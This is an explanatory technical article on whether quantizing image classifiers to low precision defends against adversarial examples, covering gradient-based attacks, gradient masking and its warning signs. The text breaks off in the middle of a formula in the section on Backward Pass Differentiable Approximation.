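# Low-precision quantization as a defense against adversarial examples, and the problem of gradient masking

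## Quantized networks, adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Quantization restricts the numbers inside a neural network to a small set of values, usually by rounding, so that each takes up fewer bits of memory than the usual 32. Engineers do this to save memory, time and energy, especially on phones and other small devices. According to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

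An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a network misclassifies it. Quantization rounds a network's numbers, which discards small differences. Adversarial examples depend on such differences, so several papers have claimed that quantized networks are harder to fool. The same observations could also have another explanation, which is that the adversarial examples still exist and the rounding may only have disabled the usual method of finding them.

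### Rounding to n bits

An image classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a non-linear function (often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). The results, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the network's prediction. The unquantized version, normally in 32-bit floating point, is called the full-precision network and is the baseline throughout.

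For a number x between 0 and 1 and a bit width of n bits, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *DoReFa-Net*, use the quantizer

Q(x) = round((2ⁿ − 1)x) / (2ⁿ − 1)

With n = 2 bits, the quantizer has four output levels: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The distance between neighbouring levels is the step size Δ = 1/(2ⁿ − 1), here 1/3. For x = 0.40, multiplying by 3 gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, and dividing by 3 gives 0.33. For x = 0.52, the product is 1.56, which rounds to 2, so the output is 0.67. The values that round to the same level form a bucket. The bucket for 0.33 runs from 1/6 to 1/2, so 0.20 and 0.40 both become 0.33, whereas 0.40 and 0.52, which are closer together, end up 1/3 apart. At 8 bits, Δ is only 1/255, so both effects are tiny.

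Most weights and activations fall outside the range 0 to 1, so a practical quantizer first picks a range from α to β and clips values beyond it. With n bits, the step size is then (β − α)/(2ⁿ − 1) (Gholami, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference*). Four bits spread over the range from 0 to 6 give steps of 0.4. Extending the range to 12 to include a few outliers increases the steps to 0.8, which makes rounding errors larger for ordinary values, since the error can reach half a step. Zhou and colleagues avoid choosing a range by squashing the weights into [0, 1], rounding them, and rescaling them to [−1, 1]; at two bits this leaves the weights −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. All these quantizers are uniform, meaning that their steps are equal. Non-uniform quantizers place more levels where the values are dense, but they are harder to run efficiently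 on ordinary hardware.

### What gets rounded, and when

Quantization can round the input, the weights or the activations, and the choice matters a good deal for robustness. Input quantization reduces the number of shades in the image before it enters the network, which can stay in full precision. Weights are fixed after training, so rounding them leaves an ordinary network with coarser coefficients, whose output still varies continuously with the image. Activations depend on the image, so a network with quantized activations rounds them on every run. Its output is then a step function of the image, constant over small regions with jumps between them.

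In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) use "weight quantization" to mean rounding only the weights and "full quantization" to mean rounding the activations too. Even in full quantization, they leave the first and last layers unquantized. Two papers on "quantized networks" may therefore study rather different kinds of network.

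A network can be quantized after training or during it. Post-training quantization rounds a finished network and needs at most a small sample of data to choose the ranges (Nagel and colleagues estimate that 500 to 1,000 unlabeled images usually suffice). Quantization-aware training includes the rounding while the network learns, so that the weights can adapt to it. Nagel and colleagues find post-training quantization good enough for most networks at 8 bits. At 4 bits and below, particularly for activations, it often fails and the network needs quantization-aware training.

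One-bit networks usually use the values −1 and +1. In *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016), every weight and hidden activation becomes +1 if it is zero or larger and −1 otherwise, which lets simple bit operations replace most of the arithmetic. The input image still uses 8-bit numbers. The paper also describes a random version, in which the probability of +1 rises from 0 to 1 as the value goes from −1 to 1. The version used matters in a robustness experiment because randomness disturbs an attack separately from low precision. Other binarized networks round only the weights.

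Ternary networks allow weights of zero as well as +1 and −1. In *Ternary weight networks*, Li, Zhang and Liu (2016) set a weight to zero if its absolute value is below a threshold, for which they suggest about 0.7 times the average absolute weight. The remaining weights become +1 or −1, multiplied by a common scaling factor. Ternary weights are considerably more expressive than binary ones, since a 3×3 filter has 19,683 possible ternary forms but only 512 binary forms. A later variant, described in *Loss-aware Weight Quantization of Deep Networks* (2018), uses separate scaling factors for positive and negative weights.

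### Training through a staircase

Networks learn by gradient descent. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how the loss, a measure of the network's error, responds to a small change in each weight, and training then adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes this response by multiplying the derivatives of all the operations between the weight and the loss. Rounding has a derivative of zero inside each bucket, where the output stays constant as the input changes, and no derivative at the edges, where the output jumps. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the network learns nothing.

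The standard way around this is the straight-through estimator (STE), which rounds as usual in the forward pass but treats rounding as the identity function, with derivative 1, in the backward pass. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. If the quantizer also clips values to a range, the substitute derivative is 1 inside that range and 0 outside. Courbariaux and colleagues do the same for the sign function, passing the gradient only where the input lies between −1 and 1, and they found that training was significantly worse without this cut-off.

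Training also keeps an unrounded copy of every weight, because a single update is too small to move a weight from one rounded value to the next. If the copy of a 2-bit weight is 0.52 and each update lowers it by 0.01, the network still uses 0.67 after two updates. The third update lowers the copy to 0.49, so the network then uses 0.33.

The STE works well in practice, though less so at one bit, as Gholami and colleagues note, but the gradient it supplies is not the true one. Bengio and colleagues call it clearly biased and point out that its sign is right for a single layer of neurons but is not guaranteed to be right when the gradient passes through several. The name also covers more than one formula. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes a crude version with a constant derivative from one derived for random binary neurons.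 These details matter beyond training because attackers need gradients too, and on a network with quantized activations, backpropagation can produce only zeros or a substitute for the true gradient.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). If a network correctly classifies an image x as class y, then x + δ is an adversarial example when the network assigns it to a different class and the perturbation δ is within the perturbation budget ε. An attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do and targeted if it must produce a particular one, which is usually harder.

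The budget is set in a norm, which measures the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many others change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so an L2 budget permits a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. A common budget for small color images is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Budgets in the two norms are hard to compare directly. If all 3,072 values in a color image of 32 by 32 pixels change by the full 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is about 1.74 on the scale from 0 to 1.

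*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single weighted sum to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose the sum has 3,072 inputs and weights of average size m. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions add up and the sum shifts by 3,072 × ε × m, or about 96m when ε is 8/255. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is only about 1.7m. Robustness to noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker. Attackers want the gradient because it gives the direction in which to move each input.

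### Four attacks that use the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, spends the whole budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image x, so each pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then clips the result to valid pixel values. The method is designed for speed and, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, does not search for the smallest perturbation that works. Because it uses only the gradient at x, it can fail to find an adversarial example when the loss surface curves.

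The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The clipping pulls every pixel back to within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but replaces the clipping with a general projection. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful attacker repeats it from several such points. For an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks δ whenever its L2 norm exceeds the budget. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2022) uses typical settings, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a step size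 of 2 and 20 iterations. With these settings, a pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of its allowed range in four steps, which leaves sixteen in which its value can still change direction.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reverses the problem. Instead of raising the loss within a fixed budget, it searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. In the L2 form that Bernhard and colleagues use, it minimizes

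‖δ‖₂ + c · F(x + δ), where F = max(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i, −κ)

Z_y is the logit of the correct class and the inner maximum is the highest logit among the others, so F falls as the gap between them shrinks. With κ = 0, F reaches zero once a wrong class's logit equals Z_y, and after that only the size of δ affects the objective. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the wrong class's logit exceeds Z_y by κ. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack finds it by binary search. A change of variables keeps the pixels between 0 and 1, so an ordinary optimizer can minimize the objective. Using logits also avoids a problem with the usual loss, whose gradient almost vanishes when a network is very confident.

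### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. For a quantized network this includes the quantizer, so the attacker can also use an STE. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but can query the model and estimate from its outputs which changes to the input help. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means building adversarial examples on a different model and trying them on the target. This can succeed because adversarial examples that fool one network often fool others.

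Bernhard and colleagues describe a realistic attack on quantized networks. Many devices run a compressed version of a well-known architecture such as ResNet. An attacker can obtain the full-precision model, which has usable gradients, compute adversarial examples on it, and present them to the device without knowing how the manufacturer quantized the model.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defense, adversarial training, involves no rounding. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a loss that gave equal weight to the original images and to FGSM versions of them, recomputed as the network changed. Mądry and colleagues stated the general aim as a min-max problem:

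min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization problem by finding the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer minimization problem by choosing weights θ that keep this worst loss low on average. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. This takes considerable computation, since ten attack steps add ten gradient computations to every update. A network trained against a weak attack also learns to resist only that attack.

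### Adversarial accuracy as an upper bound

Experimenters usually report adversarial accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack. True robustness is the share that it would classify correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Adversarial accuracy is only an upper bound on true robustness, because an attack can fail to find a perturbation that would cause an error.

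Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and PGD fools it on 500 of these, so its adversarial accuracy is 40%. The network is not robust on those 500 images, because PGD found a perturbation that works for each. We know only that PGD failed on the other 400. If a second attack with the same budget fools the network on 100 of them, at most 30% of the images can be robust, and further attacks could lower this figure but not raise it. Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be sure an attack has found the worst perturbation. Certainty would require a proof that covers every allowed perturbation.

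Without a fixed perturbation budget, the Carlini-Wagner attack can drive the accuracy of almost any network close to zero. Accuracy under this attack is therefore meaningful only together with the size of the perturbations, so Bernhard and colleagues report the average L2 and L∞ size of the successful ones.

How loose the upper bound is depends on the attack. The attack may have stopped after too few steps, which more computing time can fix. Or the gradients may not lead to the adversarial examples that exist, which researchers call gradient masking. In that case, more steps along the same gradients may achieve very little. Gradient masking is an obvious concern for networks with quantized activations, because their true derivative with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere.

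## When rounding removes a small perturbation and when it does not

The main argument for quantization as a defense is that rounding erases small changes. Supporters add that with fewer levels, the attacker has fewer distinct inputs to choose from. They also expect low-precision networks to be less linear and more regularized (less able to fit accidental details of the training data), and therefore less sensitive to small changes.

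Researchers still disagree about whether quantization protects networks against adversarial attacks. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites a finding that 8-bit networks on small devices resist some attacks better than full-precision ones. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that rounding errors instead reinforce an adversarial perturbation at each layer.

### Why small changes should vanish

The limited precision of images makes it plausible that rounding removes small perturbations. An 8-bit image discards every difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a classifier therefore has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than that. Coarser rounding seems to extend this protection to larger changes, since 3-bit levels are 1/7 apart, more than four times the common perturbation budget of 8/255. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han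 (2019) also expected low-bit values to remove small perturbations, and they call it counterintuitive that their quantized networks were less robust.

The gap in the argument is that a change smaller than a bucket can still cross the bucket's edge.

### A calculation with evenly spread values

The following simplified model, which is not a published result, takes pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, shifts each one upward by δ = 8/255, or about 0.031, and then rounds it to 3 bits. The step size Δ is 1/7, or about 0.143, and the bucket for the level 3/7 runs from 0.357 to 0.500. A value of 0.40 moves to 0.43 and stays in this bucket, so rounding removes the shift. A value of 0.48 moves to 0.51, in the next bucket, so its rounded value rises by 0.143.

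A value crosses an edge only if it starts within δ of it, which happens with probability δ/Δ, here 22%. The mean absolute change after rounding is therefore

(δ/Δ) · Δ = δ

On average, then, rounding removes nothing. It replaces many small changes with fewer large ones. The root-mean-square change, which gives large changes more weight, actually increases:

√((δ/Δ) · Δ²) = √(δΔ)

In the example it roughly doubles, from 0.031 to 0.067. Fewer bits make jumps rarer but larger:

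| Bits | Step size Δ | Values that jump | Root-mean-square change | Values an attacker can make jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 3% | 0.177 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 9% | 0.102 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 22% | 0.067 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.067 | 47% | 0.046 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 97% | 0.032 | 100% |

*MCEL* (2026), which deals with hardware errors in quantized networks, makes the same point about step size, that a disturbance changes low-bit values by larger relative amounts.

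Whether rounding shrinks a perturbation therefore depends on the norm used to measure it. Suppose the attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a small color image by 8/255. After rounding to 3 bits, about 675 values differ from the rounded original, so the L0 norm (the number of changed values) falls by more than three quarters. The L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) stays at about 96. The L2 norm rises from 1.74 to about 3.7, and the L∞ norm from 0.031 to 0.143.

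### When the attacker chooses the direction

An attacker can also choose the sign of each shift, so values just below an edge can jump up and values just above one can jump down. The share of values that can jump therefore doubles to 2δ/Δ, or 44% at 3 bits (last column of the table).

Without rounding, an attack with a budget of 8/255 moves the first-layer weighted sum of 3,072 inputs described earlier by about 96m, where m is the average size of a weight. With rounding, 22% of the inputs jump by 1/7 each in the direction the attacker wants, so the expected total shift is again 96m. This holds even if the attacker knows nothing about the rounding, provided the positions of the values within their buckets are unrelated to the weights. Rounding also amplifies the effect of random noise. With equal weights, the typical shift of the sum grows from 1.7m to 3.7m.

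An attacker who knows the thresholds can do the same damage with a smaller perturbation by changing only the 22% of values that can cross a threshold and moving each one just past it. The L2 norm of this perturbation is about 0.47, compared with 1.74 for shifting every value by the full amount.

Real activations are not evenly spread. Lin and colleagues compared the first-layer activations of clean and adversarial images before and after rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the relative difference for perturbation budgets below about 3/255 and increased it for larger ones. The even-spread model predicts an increase for both small and large budgets. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the ReLU sets many activations to zero. Values at or near zero are some way from the nearest rounding edge, so a small disturbance does not move them across it, but a larger one can. The effect of rounding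 therefore depends on the size of the disturbance inside the network, which can grow from layer to layer.

### Random thresholds

A defender can make the even-spread assumption true for every image by moving the thresholds at random. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, place the thresholds 2λ apart and shift them by a random offset. Changing one pixel value by δ then changes its rounded version with probability |δ|/(2λ), whatever the original value. The probability that any pixel in the rounded image changes is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is the L1 norm of the perturbation divided by 2λ. The classifier averages the network's output over the possible offsets, so its scores, which lie between 0 and 1, cannot change by more than the probability that the rounded image changes.

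This is a proof, so it holds against every possible attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel color images in ten classes, Levine and Feizi certified 36% of test images against any perturbation with an L1 norm of up to 4. But accuracy on clean images was only 55%, and the thresholds were so far apart that about 92% of pixel values carried no information in any single pass.

The guarantee also offers little assurance against the usual L∞ attacks. An L1 budget of 4 lets an attacker turn four values from black to white, but if the budget is spread evenly over 3,072 values, each can change by only a third of a step on the 0–255 scale. An L∞ budget of 8/255 permits an L1 norm of up to 96.

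### Nearly black-and-white images

Rounding works best on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 (black) or 1 (white), and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose every pixel is rounded to 0 or 1 with a threshold at 0.5, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3 before rounding. A black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white pixel can fall only to 0.7, so neither crosses the threshold. Only the 6% in the middle, about 47 of the 784 pixels, can switch.

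*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that an iterative white-box attack caused an error rate of at most 11.4% on an ordinary network with this rounding in front of it. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used an attack that replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. At the same budget, the network kept 75% accuracy with rounding, 81% when it was also retrained on rounded images, and none without rounding.

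Because so few pixels can switch, researchers can sometimes check every case. Chen and colleagues listed all the rounded images that an attacker could produce from a given digit and ran the network on each. If the network classified all of them correctly, no perturbation within the budget could succeed. At a budget of 0.1, this proved 96.4% of the test images robust. The network's accuracy on clean images was 98.1%, so no attack within that budget could lower it by more than 1.7 percentage points. At 0.3, the method certified only 4.3% of the images. It found almost no errors there either, but 95.7% of the images each had more than 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible rounded versions, too many to check.

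The protection disappears when pixel values are close to a rounding threshold. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives an extreme case: an image with every pixel at 0.49 or 0.51 looks uniformly gray to a person, but rounding at 0.5 can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. Fashion-MNIST is a less artificial example. It has the same format as MNIST but contains photographs of clothes in many shades of gray. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, two-level rounding lowered an ordinary network's clean accuracy on this dataset from 91% to 77%, and an attack with a budget of only 0.1 reduced accuracy to 38%.

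The protection also disappears when the attack limits how many pixels change instead of how much each one changes. Such an L0 attack can move a pixel from 0 to 1, and rounding leaves that change intact. Xu and colleagues found that one-bit rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on images from an L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack but left it at 0% on images from the L0 version. Neither attack accounted for the rounding. Rotation also helps the attacker. When *Ensemble Adversarial Training* combined a 20-degree rotation with the iterative attack, the rounded network's accuracy fell to 65%, although it misclassified fewer than 5% of digits that were only rotated.

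Rounding can even erase the difference between two digits. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows two images that people read as different digits but that become identical after thresholding at 0.5. A network that receives the thresholded images must give both the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong. Standard tests of adversarial accuracy miss this failure because they assume that the correct label never changes within the perturbation budget.

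### Fewer inputs to choose from

Rounding shrinks the attacker's search space but can still leave an enormous number of possible inputs, and the attacker needs only one that works. Xu and colleagues calculate that cutting a grayscale pixel from 8 bits to 1 leaves 1/128 of the possible values, and that doing the same to all three channels of a color pixel leaves about one in two million. But in the 3-bit model above, about 1,350 of the 3,072 values can each take one of two levels, which gives 2¹³⁵⁰, or roughly 10⁴⁰⁶, different rounded images within the budget.

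Chen and colleagues rounded the pixels of CIFAR-10 images to a palette of 300 colors chosen from the dataset and counted how many different rounded images an attacker could produce from each one. The median was about 300²⁷⁶. For MNIST images rounded to two levels, the median was about 2⁴⁷, which is still large but comes from only 47 pixels.

A coarser palette would reduce the count but also lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with single-pixel images. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into many narrow intervals that alternate between class A and class B. If there are far fewer levels than intervals, each level mixes both classes and no network can tell them apart. If there are about as many levels as intervals, the levels are so close together that a small change moves the pixel from one level to the next.

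Rounding can remove small perturbations when the data form tight clusters with wide gaps between them, as black and white pixels do. For an idealized version of such data, Chen and colleagues prove that a network that tolerates small errors of size ν in the levels also withstands any perturbation up to 5ν when its input is rounded first. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million distinct colors and no clear clusters. Rounding to eight levels per channel, or 3 bits, raised an ordinary network's accuracy under a small attack of 2/255 only from 4% to 9% and lowered its clean accuracy from 95% to 84%. Retraining on rounded images brought accuracy to 28% under the same attack and 92% on clean images, but most images were still vulnerable at this budget, which is a quarter of the usual size.

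### Less linear and more regularized

The linearity hypothesis, Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted-sum explanation of adversarial examples, was one of the main reasons Galloway, Taylor and Moussa expected binarized networks to resist attacks in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2018). The outputs of these networks change in jumps rather than gradually, and their coarse weights regularize them heavily.

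A staircase function is flat almost everywhere but follows a straight line at a larger scale, so jumps alone do not make a network less linear at that scale. This is why the weighted sum above still moved by 96m. A binarized activation is more promising because it has only one jump, at zero. If a neuron's input is far from zero, a small perturbation does not change its output, just as it does not change a black pixel after rounding. The benefit therefore depends on how many neurons have inputs close to zero.

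Binarizing the weights, on the other hand, offers no protection in a single weighted sum and may do some harm. An L∞ attack moves the sum by ε times the total absolute weight. Among weight vectors of a given Euclidean length, those with entries of equal size have the largest such total. If the original weights follow a bell curve, replacing them with plus or minus a common value, at the same length, increases the attacker's effect by about 25%. (This, too, is a simple calculation and not an experimental result.)

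Galloway and colleagues were also optimistic because they suspected that whatever makes binarized networks hard to train also makes them hard to attack step by step. But this difficulty could make attacks fail even when adversarial examples exist, and they suspected gradient masking in their plain binarized networks.

The evidence that regularization helps is mixed. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) suggests that low-precision weights force code-writing language models to rely on essential features and drop accidental ones. But Goodfellow and colleagues found that common forms of regularization, such as dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), did not make networks significantly less vulnerable. If low-precision weights do help, it must be for a more specific reason than regularization in general.

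Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, propose one. Precise weights let a network draw its decision boundaries tightly around the training data, whereas coarse weights force it to leave more room. In their geometric model, the average L2 distance from an input to the nearest boundary is about

1 / (2^(q+1/2) · d^(3/2))

for q-bit weights and d input values, so each additional bit halves the distance. The model assumes that the network divides the input space as finely as its weights allow, which is very pessimistic. For one-bit weights and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it gives a distance of about 0.000016, and the actual networks did far better than the model's lower bound.

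Gorsline and colleagues tested small networks with 100 hidden neurons and weights of 1 to 10 bits. On MNIST, more bits improved accuracy under FGSM attacks with a budget below about 0.01 and reduced it under stronger attacks, where binary weights did best. On a harder task, separating two interlocking spirals in two dimensions, networks with very few bits performed close to chance even without an attack. The MNIST result fits the idea of wider margins, but FGSM takes only one step along the gradient, and Gorsline and colleagues name gradient masking as a possible reason why their one-bit ReLU networks resisted the attacks so well.

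## What gradient masking is, how to detect it and how attacks get around it

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients but often still vulnerable. One of its examples is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. Rounding can mask the gradient even in a classifier with a single input.

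### Rounding in one dimension

Take a classifier with one input x between 0 and 1 and the score

s(x) = 0.55 − x

Suppose a classifier computes a score from a single number x and predicts class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The original input is x = 0.42, which belongs to class A, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.15. At 0.42 the score is 0.13 and its derivative is −1, so the attacker raises x to lower the score. At 0.57, the highest value allowed, the score is −0.02 and the classifier wrongly predicts B.

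Now suppose the classifier first rounds its input to the nearest tenth. The input 0.42 becomes 0.4, with a score of 0.15. Every value between 0.35 and 0.45 gives the same score, so the derivative is zero. FGSM multiplies the budget by the sign of the derivative, which is zero, so it leaves the input unchanged. PGD does the same, however many steps it takes. With a random start, PGD succeeds only if the start is already beyond 0.55. But 0.57 rounds to 0.6, which has a score of −0.05, so it is still an adversarial example. The two classifiers agree on every input except 0.55 itself, because the decision boundary coincides with the edge of a bucket, so rounding hides the gradient without changing the robustness.

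The score 0.75 − x also has a derivative of −1, so the attacker knows which way to move x, but no change within the budget takes 0.42 past the boundary at 0.75. This classifier is robust at 0.42 without gradient masking.

Gradient masking also defeats methods that estimate robustness without running an attack, such as CLEVER, which estimates how sensitive a network is from its gradients at randomly sampled points. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) applied a staircase function with 255 steps to the input of a sensitive network. The network still works at 8-bit precision, but nearly every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER rates it as highly robust. Replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp makes the function continuous but hardly improves the estimate, because few samples fall on a ramp.

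### Masking by design and masking through training

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by the design of a defense, such as one that rounds activations. Networks can also learn to mask their gradients during training, without any operation that blocks them.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes such a case in the image classifier Inception v3, which other researchers had trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack. With a budget of 16/256, a single-step white-box attack caused an error rate of 26.6%, while examples built on a different, undefended network caused 36.3%. Training had made the network's gradient misleading, which lowers the training loss just as real robustness would. The loss curved so sharply near each image that the gradient pointed in a poor direction,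 even though its average norm was larger than in the ordinary version of the network (0.17 compared with 0.10). Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the attack much stronger.

A check for zero gradients would therefore have missed this case. Masking can also be partial, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring its extent instead of testing whether it is present.

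### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues divide obfuscated gradients into three kinds, and a quantized network can produce all of them.

Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect because of non-differentiable operations or numerical instability. Rounding inputs or activations shatters the gradient, and a straight-through estimator may replace it with a misleading one. Ordinary floating-point numbers can also shatter gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that networks trained on voting data often assigned a probability of exactly 1 to one class and had zero gradients, which it traces to limited numerical precision. A modified loss function solved the problem.

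Stochastic gradients depend on randomness in the network at test time. In the random binarization described by Courbariaux and colleagues, an activation of 0.2 becomes +1 with a probability of 60% and −1 otherwise. Each run sends the image through a slightly different network, so a gradient from one run may be of little use in the next.

Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues found them mainly in defenses that run a network repeatedly on its own output, which amounts to a very deep network. A clipped straight-through estimator can also make gradients vanish. If the clipping blocks the gradient at half the neurons in every layer, only about one in a thousand paths through ten layers carries it. Binarized networks can produce very large logits, where the usual loss is almost flat.

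### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five experimental results that should not occur if the gradients are useful and the attack works properly:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can correct its course after every step, so it should be at least as strong. If it is weaker, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss that one large step jumps over.
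- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, and more.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget succeed on fewer than 100% of images. With no limit, the attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class. In the rounded example above, PGD stays at 0.42 even when it may move anywhere.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. In the example, values above 0.55 make up a fifteenth of the permitted range, so 100 random guesses find one with a probability of 99.9%. For images, Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 guesses or more.
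- A larger budget does not increase the success rate. Any change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so success should rise clearly and never fall. On one of the networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, it did not rise steadily.

The black-box comparison is particularly useful because it gives numbers. Papernot and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with one budget and attacked them with another, either directly or with examples transferred from a substitute network:

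| Training budget | Attack budget | Success of direct attack | Success of transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

The transferred examples worked much better than the direct ones after training with the smaller budget, which is a clear sign of masking. After training with the larger budget, the gap was tiny at 0.3, and at 0.4 the direct examples worked better.

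For 8-bit networks, this comparison shows no sign of gradient masking. *AERIAL* (2026) tested networks that classify recordings of brain activity. A direct attack on an 8-bit network reduced its accuracy to 22.57%, and adversarial examples made on the full-precision version reduced it to 22.78%. In one comparison, the gradients of the two versions were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means the same direction). Such similarity is expected with quantization steps as small as 1/255, and it is little evidence about networks with one to four bits.

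A warning sign may come from poor attack settings rather than masking. For example, twenty PGD steps of size 0.1 on the 0–255 scale move a pixel by at most 2. With a budget of 8, FGSM can move it by the full 8 in one step, so it could easily beat that PGD attack on an ordinary network.

### Why passing all five tests proves nothing

The five tests compare attacks with one another, so they cannot reveal adversarial examples that all the attacks miss. In the earlier example, PGD fooled a network on 500 of the 900 images that the network had classified correctly. Suppose that, within the same budget, FGSM fools it on 300 and transferred examples on 250. Suppose also that PGD succeeds on 700 with twice the budget and on all 900 with no limit, and that random sampling finds no adversarial examples that PGD missed. None of the warning signs appears, but the gradients could still be misleading around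 the other 400 images. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case of masking.

Random sampling is an especially weak test when there are many inputs. In the example above, only one value had to land in a particular fifteenth of its range. If ten independent values all had to do so, each guess would have about a one in 580 billion chance of succeeding, and 100,000 guesses would almost certainly all fail.

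Some papers nevertheless treat passing this test as proof of robustness. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) describes a defense that includes rounding to fewer bits. Gradient-based attacks succeeded in 31.2–37.2% of cases and attacks without gradients in 18.7–31.5%, and the paper concludes that the consistency "indicates genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". This is the order expected without masking, but it would also appear if both groups of attacks were too weak. Only a stronger attack or a proof could show whether the defense is robust.

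### Replacing the missing derivative

Rounding has no useful derivative, so the most direct way around it is to substitute one. Athalye and colleagues call their method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the network forward with the real rounding, but on the backward pass uses the derivative of a similar smooth function for the rounding step.

If a defense applies an operation g that changes the image only slightly before it reaches the classifier f, the identity function is a good stand-in, and the approximation is

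∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

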